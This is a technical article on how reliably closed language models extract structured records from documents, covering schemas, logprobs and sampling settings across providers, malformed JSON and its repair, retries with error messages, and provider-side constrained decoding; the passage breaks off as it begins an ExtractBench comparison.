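# Reliability of Closed Language Models for Structured Extraction: Format Errors, Inconsistency and Confidence Estimates

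## The task, the access a user has, and how reliability is measured

In structured extraction, a language model turns a document into a record with fixed, named fields. Companies use it on invoices, contracts, medical notes and application forms, mostly to replace manual data entry. The record usually goes straight into other software without anyone reading it, so an error that a reader would catch in a chat answer can lead to a wrong payment.

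Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that providers run them on their own servers and customers' programs send requests to them through an API (application programming interface). A customer with black-box access has to judge a model's reliability from its input and output text alone.

### One invoice, five fields

An invented invoice is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

> Northgate Supplies Ltd, INV-2071, 03/04/2026, subtotal 1,000.00, VAT 200.00, total due 1,200.00

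The buyer's accounting system needs the supplier, the invoice number, the date, the total due and the buyer's purchase order number, if there is one. A schema puts this list into a form that a program can check: it names the fields, gives their types and marks the ones that must appear. Here it is in JSON Schema, a common notation for describing JSON, which in turn is a plain-text format for named values:

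```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier":       {"type": "string"},
    "invoice_number": {"type": "string"},
    "date":           {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "total_due":      {"type": "number"},
    "purchase_order": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "invoice_number", "date",
               "total_due", "purchase_order"],
  "additionalProperties": false
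}
```

And this is the correct record:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Northgate Supplies Ltd",
  "invoice_number": "INV-2071",
  "date": "2026-04-03",
  "total_due": 1200.00,
  "purchase_order": null
}
```

The model can copy the supplier and the invoice number. The date is harder, because the schema requires year, month and day in that order, and 03/04/2026 could be 3 April or 4 March. Northgate is British, so 3 April is right, but the only hints on the page that it is British are "Ltd" and "VAT".

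A model could return the subtotal, 1000.00, instead of the total due. This mistake is hard to spot by eye because the amount does appear on the invoice. The invoice has no purchase order number. The schema requires that field but allows it to be null (JSON's marker for "no value"), so null is the correct answer, and leaving the field out breaks the schema. A model could also fill the field with a plausible but wrong value, such as INV-2071.

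### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a few characters. At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit; a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. The softmax formula turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

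$T$ is the temperature. The system then samples the next token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), appends it to the text and repeats the step.

Suppose the model has written `2026-0` in the date field and the next token is a single digit. Let "4" (for April) have a logit of 2 and "3" (for March) a logit of 1, with every other token too unlikely to matter. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so about one run in four dates the invoice to March. At $T = 0.5$ they are 0.88 and 0.12, and at $T = 2$ they are 0.62 and 0.38. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of "4" approaches 1. Temperature changes how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, but not which token is most likely.

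Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. With top-k, the system samples only from the $k$ most probable tokens. With top-p, it keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their probabilities add up to $p$, and drops the rest. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only A and B. For the Northgate date at $T = 1$, a top-p of 0.7 would leave "4" as the only candidate.

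APIs that report token probabilities usually report them as logarithms, or logprobs. A probability of 0.73 has a logprob of about −0.31, and a probability of 1 has a logprob of 0. The probability of a whole value is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the document and everything the model has written before that token. Equivalently, the value's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. If INV-2071 takes three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, its probability is about 0.96.

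That 0.96 is the probability that the model writes this particular string, not the probability that the string is the correct invoice number. The two may be correlated, but how closely has to be measured. The alternative tokens are often more useful than the chosen one. In the date example, a list of the most likely tokens at that position would show "3" at 0.27, a fairly direct sign that a second reading of the date was available to the model.

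### What a user can see and set in late 2026

OpenAI's documentation lists all of this except top-k. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the Chat Completions API, a user can set the temperature between 0 and 2, ask for the logprob of every output token, see up to 20 alternatives at each position, and add a bias to the logit of any chosen token before sampling. Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, may not accept every parameter, according to the same page.

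OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, has a "none" setting, so neither gives users token probabilities. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow "none", and the instruction does not apply at that setting. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

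This restriction is older than GPT-6. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said they had used logprobs to judge confidence in a question-answering system's replies, but lost access to them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another said the restriction began with o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. Staying on the old models is only a temporary solution, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

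Even with reasoning turned off, requests for logprobs have sometimes failed. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tried four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the token the model produced, but three returned a server error when users requested two or more alternatives per position. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 worked with 20 alternatives but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A few real requests are worth trying before building on logprobs from a GPT-6 model.

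None of the nineteen parameters listed in Anthropic's *Create a Message* returns a token probability. Users have also lost control over sampling. Since Claude Opus 4.7, a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k has produced an error, and Anthropic kept this rule for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit all three. For the preceding model, Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the exact limits: temperature 1.0 or unset, top-p 0.99 or unset, and no top-k. Those limits suggest that the model samples at a temperature of 1, well above the near-zero setting that many people choose for extraction.

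A user cannot switch off reasoning on Fable 5.2; the model determines when and how much to reason. The model also does not accept a prefill, where the user writes the first characters of the answer (such as an opening brace) and the model continues from there.

Google's latest general-use Gemini models also no longer support several parameters, including temperature, top-k, top-p and the number of candidate answers, according to code comments in its configuration guide, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*. Access to logprobs depends on how a request is made. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, forum user LossFunctionary reported getting them from the older generateContent method through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but finding no such option in the newer Interactions API. The reply on Google's forum was that this was "working as intended".

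Google Cloud still lists logprob fields in the Vertex AI request format, but it also lists temperature there, so a listed field is weak evidence that any one model supports it. Logprob support in Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available on 13 October, therefore needs testing before a user relies on it.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | Google: latest general-use Gemini models |
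|---|---|---|---|
| Output that must fit a JSON schema | Yes | Yes, with one exception (below) | Yes |
| Temperature and top-p | No | No | No |
| Token probabilities | No; some smaller GPT-6 models, with reasoning off | No | Not in the Interactions API; fields exist in Vertex AI, support depends on the model |
| Several answers from one request | Up to 128 in Chat Completions, if the model supports it | No | No |
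| Amount of reasoning | Low to max | Low to max | Adjustable "thinking level" |

Users have kept or gained control only in the first row. All three providers accept a schema with a request, and a provider can enforce it by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. The exception at Anthropic is that organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use the feature on Fable 5.2. Anthropic advises them to validate the output in their own code.

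An API can ignore a setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, silently ignores the temperature in requests for Claude Opus 4.7. The developer Schmalbach reports the same for two Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and adds that Google plans to have future generations reject requests that set a temperature. Until then, a team can set the temperature to 0 in an extraction pipeline, get no error, and wrongly believe that its records were generated at that temperature.

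Seeds offer little help in making output repeatable. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so that the same request should give the same answer. OpenAI never guaranteed identical output and now marks the parameter as deprecated, and Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" for its version.

### Three questions about one record

"Is the extraction reliable?" bundles together three questions that need separate answers.

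Output is valid if it parses and fits the schema. If the model copies the amount exactly from the invoice and writes `"total_due": 1,200.00`, the record does not parse, because a comma ends a value in JSON. If the model puts quotation marks around the amount, the record parses but does not fit the schema, which requires a number rather than a string.

*Are the values right?* A record with a total due of 1000.00 is valid, but the amount is wrong, and a buyer who pays it underpays Northgate by 200.00.

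*Does the same input give the same output?* One run may produce 2026-04-03 and the next 2026-03-04, both valid.

Disagreement between runs limits how accurate they can be. A field has one correct value, so if six of ten runs return April and four return March, at most six are right. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because a model can return the same wrong value, such as 1000.00, in all ten runs.

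These questions also differ in how much work they take to answer. A program can check every record for validity at almost no cost, and anyone can test repeatability by paying for a second request. Somebody has to read the invoice and write down the correct record to learn whether the values are right, which is the work that extraction was supposed to remove. People therefore do this for only a sample of documents. For the rest, they would like a confidence score for each field, a number between 0 and 1, to use in place of the manual check.

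### Value accuracy, calibration, ECE and AUROC

**Value accuracy** is the share of fields whose value is correct. A Northgate record with only the date wrong has a value accuracy of 4/5, or 0.8.

Measured accuracy depends on what counts as a match. Two teams that disagree on whether "Northgate Supplies Limited" is a correct supplier name will report different accuracies for the same output. Accuracy averaged over fields is also generally higher than the share of records with every field correct. If value accuracy is 0.92 and errors are independent across the five fields, only about 66% of records are entirely correct. Fields that are usually empty can also inflate accuracy. If nine in ten invoices have no purchase order number, a model that always writes null scores 0.9 on that field.

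**Calibration** is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a system gives 50 fields a confidence score of 0.8 and 40 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that score.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** condenses calibration into one number. It sorts the fields into $B$ bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

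$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of fields and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. Suppose that out of 100 fields, 60 get a score of 0.95 and 40 get a score of 0.70. If 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right, the accuracies are 0.90 and 0.60. The gaps between score and accuracy are then 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

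A low ECE does not make a score useful. In this example 78 of the 100 fields are right, so a system that gave every field a score of 0.78 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help a reviewer decide which fields to check. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, since overconfidence in one group of fields can cancel out underconfidence in another when a wide bin contains both.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correct fields from wrong ones, which a constant score cannot do. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The 100 fields above contain 78 correct and 22 wrong ones, which gives 1,716 pairs of one correct and one wrong field. The correct field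 scores higher in 864 pairs and the two tie in 708, so the AUROC is (864 + 354) / 1,716, or about 0.71.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.71 but raises the ECE from 0.07 to about 0.36. The halved scores would still work for sending the most doubtful tenth of the fields to a human reviewer, but not for approving every field above 0.9, because no field would score that high.

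## Malformed output and its repair

Asking for JSON in a prompt makes JSON likely but does not guarantee it. Unless the provider adds constrained decoding, token-by-token sampling does not check the reply against JSON's grammar or the schema, so the form of the reply depends on patterns in the training data. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small language models into a mobile app, attributes one common failure, JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences, to training text that contains code, which is full of these fences. The fences are lines of three backticks that mark where a block of code begins and ends.

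### Six faults in one reply

A model might return this for the Northgate invoice:

````text
Here is the extracted record:
```json
{
  "supplier": "Northgate Supplies Ltd",
  "invoice_no": "INV-2071",
  "date": "2026-04-03",
  "total_due": "1200.00",
}
```
````

All the values in the reply are correct, but a strict parser rejects it at the first letter because a sentence comes before the JSON. The JSON is also wrapped in a code fence and has a comma after the last field, which JSON forbids. The model has renamed the key (field name) `invoice_number`, returned the amount as a string and left out `purchase_order`.

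*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often recent closed models return malformed output. Verma tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which filled in three records in a row as steps toward answering a question. Each prompt contained the schema and told the model to return only JSON, without code fences. Pydantic, a Python validation library, then checked the reply.

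Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and 681 of those failures had a code fence. Failure rates differed widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures and put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts, despite the instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 never used a fence and failed in 4.9% of attempts, and the three GPT-5.6 models failed in 3.5% to 5.3%.

Syntax errors were much rarer. Once Verma removed the fences, all 681 replies parsed, although about half still violated the schema. In *LatentMD* (2026), every tested model's JSON parsed 100% of the time, even with five or more levels of nesting. Trailing commas and unclosed brackets occur mostly in older and smaller models. For example, Biskupski and Kleber found in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) that Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put spaces inside keys.

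Keys and types can also go wrong in ways the sample reply doesn't show. The small models in *Less Is More* sometimes translated keys into the language of the answer, writing "palabra" for "word", so a French invoice might come back with the key "fournisseur" instead of "supplier". GPT-4o returned the schema itself instead of a filled-in record in 29 of 70 first attempts at the last of Verma's three records, while the GPT-5.6 models never did. These counts exclude numbers returned as strings, because Pydantic by default converts them without an error.

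Truncation, a different kind of failure, occurs when a model reaches its output token limit in the middle of a record. Repetition can cause this even when the correct record is short. In *templar* (2026), a system that drafts templates for radiology reports, one model wrote a list of 1,719 entries with only six distinct values.

Hidden reasoning can also use up the token limit and leave an empty reply. In *API responsed with no "content" key*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ganwumeng described getting no text from Gemini 3 Pro in nearly 60% of requests with a limit of 2,000 tokens. In the post's example, the model used 1,997 tokens (2,257 in total minus 260 in the prompt) without producing any visible text. One forum post is weak evidence for the rate, but Verma recorded a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 5 returned nothing after reaching its limit of 4,096 output tokens. Empty replies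 can have other causes too. DeepSeek's *JSON Output*, the documentation for a setting that makes the model return valid JSON, warns that the API may occasionally return empty content.

### Repairing the reply

Before repairing malformed output, a program should check why the model stopped. APIs report a finish reason, and "length" means the token limit cut the reply off. In that case, the program should send a new request with a higher limit, because repair cannot recover text the model did not generate.

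A second reply that is not cut off may still omit content. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) describes a model that hit its 1,024-token limit while extracting the links in a diagram. With a limit of 2,048, it returned a valid record, but for one node the record listed only two of the five outgoing links, plus one incorrect link.

A complete reply goes through four steps. For the sample reply above, they work like this:

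1. **Strip the wrapper.** The program discards everything outside the outermost braces, which removes the opening sentence and the fence.
2. **Parse leniently.** A tolerant parser ignores the trailing comma.
3. **Normalise keys and types.** A list of known aliases turns `invoice_no` into `invoice_number`, and a conversion turns `"1200.00"` into a number.
4. **Validate.** The program checks the result against the original schema, which still fails because `purchase_order` is missing.

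Asking the model again is safer than having the program fill the gap with null. Null happens to be correct for Northgate, but the same code would also write null for an invoice whose purchase order number the model had skipped, and that record would then pass validation.

Most repairs are safe under some condition and can change a value without warning when it does not hold:

| Repair | Safe when | What can go wrong |
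|---|---|---|
| Remove fences and surrounding text | The reply contains exactly one JSON object | The model writes a draft and then a correction, and the program keeps the draft |
| Remove a trailing comma | A closing brace or bracket follows | Very little |
| Add a missing closing brace | The last value is complete | `"total_due": 12`, cut off before the last digits, becomes a total of 12 |
| Rename a key | The name is on a fixed list of aliases | A rule that accepts any key containing "total" accepts `subtotal` |
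| Turn a string into a number | The program knows the decimal mark | "1.200" on a German invoice becomes 1.2 |
| Reformat a date | The program knows the order of day and month | 03/04/2026 becomes 4 March |
| Fill a missing key with null | Another check has confirmed that the document has no such value | A purchase order number disappears |

Replies sometimes contain more than one JSON object. Of 115 outputs that a strict parser rejected in *templar*, 17 started the JSON a second time, for example in a second fenced block.

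Off-the-shelf tools make both safe and unsafe repairs. According to its PyPI page, the Python library *json_repair* fixes missing quotes, commas and brackets, but it also fills in missing values with an empty string or null. If the user supplies a schema, it can fill in required fields, convert types and drop properties that the schema forbids. In the sample reply, dropping forbidden properties would delete `invoice_no` along with the correct invoice number. The library has a strict mode that raises an error for duplicate keys, missing separators and other ambiguous input, but users cannot combine it with a schema.

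Two systems handle the risk more carefully. *templar* keeps only structures that are complete in the output and never adds keys or values. *HYVE* (2026), which prepares machine data for language models, compares each repaired object with the original text and stores whatever it could not recover in a separate field, so that no data is silently lost. An extraction pipeline can get much of the same benefit by saving the raw reply and a list of repairs with each record.

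Key names need similar care. The evaluation code in *GutenOCR* (2026), which covers models that read text from page images, renames any key containing "text" or "label" to `text`. This works for records with little more than a text and a position, but an invoice has too many similar key names (subtotal, total, total due, total VAT) for matching on part of a key to work.

### Retrying with the error message

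If validation still fails, the program can return the reply to the model together with the validator's errors. Verma allowed up to three such retries, and 679 of the 704 records that failed at first eventually passed. The study did not test retries without the error messages, so it is unclear how much the messages contributed.

The 25 remaining failures show how a poor error message can waste retries. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24, all on records with a text field that was too long. The first attempt already contained the length error, but the parser stopped at the code fence and reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out. Verma therefore suggests removing the fence before validating, so that the message reports the length error, but has not tested whether this helps.

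*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends that the message sent back to the model give the place of the error, what the validator found and what it expected. For the sample reply, that could be "`purchase_order`: key missing, expected a string or null". In 15 text-adventure games, results with raw error messages did not improve between four and eight calls, while structured messages continued to help one of the two models up to six. Shrimal, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied extraction itself in *PARSE*. Their system tells the model about missing fields, values that do not appear in the source text and broken schema rules, and they found 92% fewer extraction errors within the first retry.

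By contrast, *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models that had made an invalid query in a search task did better with silent retries than with an explanation, because they often repeated the query after seeing their error. But those queries broke the rules of the task, not the output format, so the result may not apply to errors such as a missing key. A pipeline could try both methods, first retrying with the error message and then making the last attempt a fresh request without the failed reply.

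Retries need a limit because the model can't correct some errors without making up data. If the Northgate schema required `purchase_order` to be a string, the validator would reject null every time, and the model could pass only by inventing a number. A retry can also change fields that were already right. Comparing the two replies takes little compute, and a change in any field that the error message did not mention is a good reason to send the record to a person. Retries also add cost. Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run of three records, compared with 3.15 for Opus 4.8.

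### How much clean-up gains

Kotte (2026), in *PromptPort*, measured the effect of cleaning up model output, using 37,346 short texts about photographs. Each model had to return six fields, such as the camera, the lens and the aperture. Kotte scored the output of six small open models twice, first with a strict parser and then after a clean-up much like the four steps above, except that it filled missing keys with null. The score is F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values the model found.

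Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.116 to 0.246, Qwen-7B's from 0.421 to 0.588, and that of Gemma-9B, the best model, from 0.685 to 0.745. Code fences caused 35–45% of the strict failures, surrounding prose another 20–30%, and malformed JSON only 5–10%.

Kotte argues that extraction fails in production because of formatting, not because models lack understanding. The scores only partly support this. Clean-up more than doubled Gemma-2B's score, but the result, 0.246, is still far too low to use. The gap between the best and worst model shrank only from 0.569 to 0.499, so most of the difference between models was not due to format.

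A larger gain came from a verifier, a small classifier that reads the text and a candidate record and estimates whether each field's value is right. PromptPort starts from the best model's record, replaces a value when the verifier scores another model's much higher, and returns null when no candidate scores high enough. This raised the score from 0.745 to 0.890, close to the 0.896 possible when the correct answers are used to make every choice. The verifier needs several models' answers for each text. Kotte trained it on 248,964 labelled examples, and few companies have that many labelled invoices. Kotte measured the gain only on camera data.

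Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, compared ways of asking. They gave 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o 995 synthetic emails, such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. The five strategies differ in whether the prompt contains the schema and an example, and in whether a setting in the API demands JSON or the full schema. Each strategy covers more than 21,000 outputs:

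| Schema and example in prompt | API format setting | Entirely correct | No usable record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | JSON | 2,271 | 726 |
| Yes | None | 7,791 | 1,597 |
| Yes | JSON | 6,800 | 445 |
| No | Full schema | 6,129 | 135 |
| Yes | Full schema | 7,646 | 18 |

Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that the prompting strategy matters more than the size of the model. Their evidence is convincing for whether a model returns a usable record at all, since adding the full schema as an API setting cut failures from 1,597 to 18. The setting did not increase the number of entirely correct records, however, because many of the newly usable outputs had wrong values. The comparison also overstates the effect of prompting, because the prompt in the worst strategy never told the models which fields to return.

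Model size still mattered among the smaller models. When the schema was given only in the prompt, Gemma 3's combined score for values and whole records rose from 0.49 at 1 billion parameters to 0.72 at 12 billion, but only to 0.74 at 27 billion.

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on maths problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in valid JSON. With a short prompt asking for JSON, Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems and GPT-4o solved 95.7%, but both scored zero because they put every reply in a code fence. Without a system prompt, the models solved up to 85% of the problems and also scored zero, as expected, since they had not been asked for JSON.

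The study's remedy is an optimiser called AloLab. It runs the target model on sample problems, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for patterns in the failures and rewrite the prompt, and repeats this three times. Scores on the arithmetic problems rose to between 84% and 87% for the small models and to 95.2% for GPT-4o.

For Gemma and GPT-4o, a few lines of code to strip the fence would probably have worked as well, since the new scores are no higher than the share of problems the models had already solved. The optimiser helped more on a harder set of problems, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote formulas in LaTeX, which uses many backslashes. In JSON a backslash starts a special code, so `\sqrt` makes the record unparseable, while `\times` parses as a tab followed by "imes". The new prompt included an instruction to write "sqrt(5)" instead, and the score rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku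 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser, results varied more, and Llama's arithmetic score, which averaged 61%, differed widely between runs.

Almost all the models in these three studies are small and open, and the only closed one, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The large gains from clean-up may not carry over to frontier models, whose output needs less of it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found nearly perfect JSON from all 21 models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although many of the values were wrong. In Verma's tests, GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 failed mostly on text-length limits and identifier rules, neither of which the Northgate schema has.

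A newer model can be worse at following a format than the one it replaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, but its successor, Sonnet 5, used one in 41 of 313. A pipeline that has worked without a clean-up step can therefore start to fail when its owner changes models.

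## Schema enforcement by the provider

Clean-up and retries handle malformed output after the model writes it, while constrained decoding prevents most of it by blocking tokens that would break the schema. Users of a closed model cannot add constrained decoding themselves because it requires access to the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's API for that reason.

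OpenAI added schema enforcement to its API in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that GPT-4o with enforcement matched the schema in 100% of OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, compared with less than 40% for a GPT-4 model from June 2023. Because the models differ, it is unclear how much of the gain came from enforcement.

### One step on the invoice date

The provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts count as valid records. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that then produces the record:

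1. The grammar software works out which tokens can come next, given the text so far.
2. The model computes its usual probabilities for all tokens.
3. The system sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (this is called masking) and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The system samples a token, appends it and returns to the first step, until the record is complete.

Let $p(t)$ be the model's probability for token $t$ at this point in the text, and let $m(t)$ be 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it does not. The new probability is then

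$$q(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} m(t')\,p(t')}$$

Suppose the model has written `"date": "2026-` for the Northgate invoice and has three candidates for the next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `04` | 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `03` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `Apr` | 0.20 | No | 0 |

The mask rules out 2026-Apr-03, which breaks the date format. It doesn't determine whether the invoice is from April or March, since both months fit the schema. It also lowers the model's probability for April from 0.80, summed over the two spellings, to 0.75.

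Often the grammar leaves only one way to continue. After the supplier's name, for example, the text `"invoice_number": "` must follow, and some software inserts it without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, this shortcut helped the open-source tool Guidance cut the time per token on one set of schemas from 15.4 milliseconds without enforcement to 6.4. Two other tools, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds, so enforcement can make generation faster or slower.

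Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, warns that the first request with a new schema takes longer because the grammar has to compile. Anthropic then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It also adds a system prompt explaining the expected format, so turning the feature on changes the model's input as well as its output.

### How an allowed token can produce a wrong value

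The mask allows any token that can lead to a valid record, however unlikely the model is to write that record, so it can produce strange values.

Suppose the model has written `"total_due": 1` and gives a probability of 0.9 to "2", which would lead to 1200.00, and 0.1 to a comma, which would lead to 1,200.00. The grammar allows the comma because another field has to follow, and JSON separates fields with commas. But if the system picks the comma, the grammar forbids the "200" that the model would write next and allows only the next key, `"purchase_order"`. The finished record is valid but gives the total due as 1 instead of 1200.

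The model would almost never write this record without the mask. If it gives a probability of 0.001 to starting a new field after "1,", the record's probability is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, compared with 0.9 for the correct total. About 1 in 9,000 valid records would then have a total of 1, compared with 1 in 10 when the mask is applied.

Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000, but the grammar forbids the comma, so it writes 890000 instead.

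Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out what the probabilities should be. Their target is the model's own distribution, limited to valid texts and rescaled once over whole texts instead of at every token. To sample from it token by token, the system would have to weight each token by $c$, the probability that the model, continuing freely after that token, would finish with a valid text:

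$$Q(t) = \frac{p(t)\,c(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t')\,c(t')}$$

Constrained decoding in effect replaces $c$ with 1 wherever $c$ is above zero. In the invoice example, $c$ is close to 1 for "2" and only 0.001 for the comma, but the mask treats the two alike.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, and the rate fell to 30%. The model started with 0 or 1 about equally often, and after a 0 the grammar forced it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings. The probability of 00000 should then be 1/17, but masking raises it to 1/2.

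Calculating $c$ exactly is infeasible because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm that improves its estimates of $c$ with each text it samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that this algorithm can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. That makes it impractical for a pipeline that extracts one record per invoice.

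The size of the distortion depends on how often the model would break the schema without the mask. If it would write a valid record 99% of the time, masking can shift the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point from the exact target, because the masked distribution and the target both give each valid record at least the probability that the unmasked model gave it. Frontier models usually come close to this rate on short schemas. Format instructions still help with enforcement on, because a model told to write amounts without thousands separators would be less likely to produce the comma even without the mask.

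### What the guarantee leaves out

According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit before the record is complete. Anthropic lists both exceptions as well. Its API returns a refusal with status code 200, the code for a successful request, and charges for the tokens. A program therefore needs to check the stop reason as well as API errors to detect a refusal.

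Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of values in an enum, a fixed list of permitted strings. If a schema allows "Tax Invoice" and "Credit note", the model may return "Credit Note", with no error or special stop reason. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing these values.

Some rules cannot go into the grammar. Anthropic does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on string length, or recursive schemas, and it supports a minimum number of list items only if the minimum is 0 or 1. If a schema requires the total due to be at least zero, Anthropic returns an error instead of a record. Some of its client libraries can rewrite such a schema before sending it and validate the response afterwards, but the user's program still has to handle records that fail validation. Anthropic's enforcement would not have prevented the text-length failures in Verma's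 tests.

The limits on fields that may be empty affect extraction most:

| Limit per request at Anthropic | Value |
|---|---|
| Optional fields (not listed as required) | 24 |
| Fields with more than one possible type, such as string or null | 16 |
| Time to compile the grammar | 180 seconds |

The Northgate schema is far below these limits, with no optional fields and one nullable field. But real documents often lack values, and a larger schema in the same style could have only 16 nullable fields. Another 24 fields could be optional. Anthropic explains that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and that fields with several types are especially hard to compile. A schema within all the published limits can still fail with the message "Schema is too complex for compilation."

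One way around this is to make a field required, with a single type and a default value, such as an empty string for a missing purchase order number. The receiving software must then treat an empty string as "none". Another way is to split the schema across several requests.

Users also have to choose between schema enforcement and Anthropic's citations feature, which links the model's statements to passages in the source document, because a request that uses both returns an error. This is a loss for extraction, since a citation would let a reviewer quickly find an extracted amount on the page.

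### How many schemas providers accept

Geng and colleagues measured how these restrictions affect schemas from actual software projects. Their benchmark contains 9,558 schemas, and they tested OpenAI, Gemini and four open-source tools on most of them. For each set, they counted how many schemas a system accepted and how many of those led to valid output. OpenAI and Guidance, which did best among the open-source tools, compare as follows:

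| Schemas | OpenAI: accepted | OpenAI: valid if accepted | Guidance: accepted | Guidance: valid if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 89% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 30% | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 13% | 92% | 79% | 87% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 9% | 100% | 60% | 69% |
| Kubernetes (server configuration) | 21% | 100% | 98% | 92% |

Gemini accepted 86% of the function-call schemas, 8% of the smallest GitHub schemas shown here, and less than 1% of each of the other six sets. Geng and colleagues conclude that the closed providers chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably. This tradeoff mostly benefits users, because a rejected schema causes an error during development instead of bad records later from an unenforced rule.

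The rates of valid output are not directly comparable, because Guidance ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a much weaker model than OpenAI's. Guidance's first place also deserves some caution because the researchers released the benchmark through the Guidance project's own code repository. The acceptance rates date from January 2025. The GitHub schemas are older than the providers' features, so the people who wrote them could not have accounted for the restrictions. A team that designs a schema for one provider should have far fewer rejections.

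### ExtractBench with and without enforcement

The most direct comparison for extraction comes from Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*. They collected 35 PDFs with a total of 2,076 pages, wrote a schema for each of five document types, and had people fill in the correct records, which took 67.9 hours. Six models then extracted a record from every PDF, for a total of 210 attempts: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first round, the schema appeared only in the prompt:

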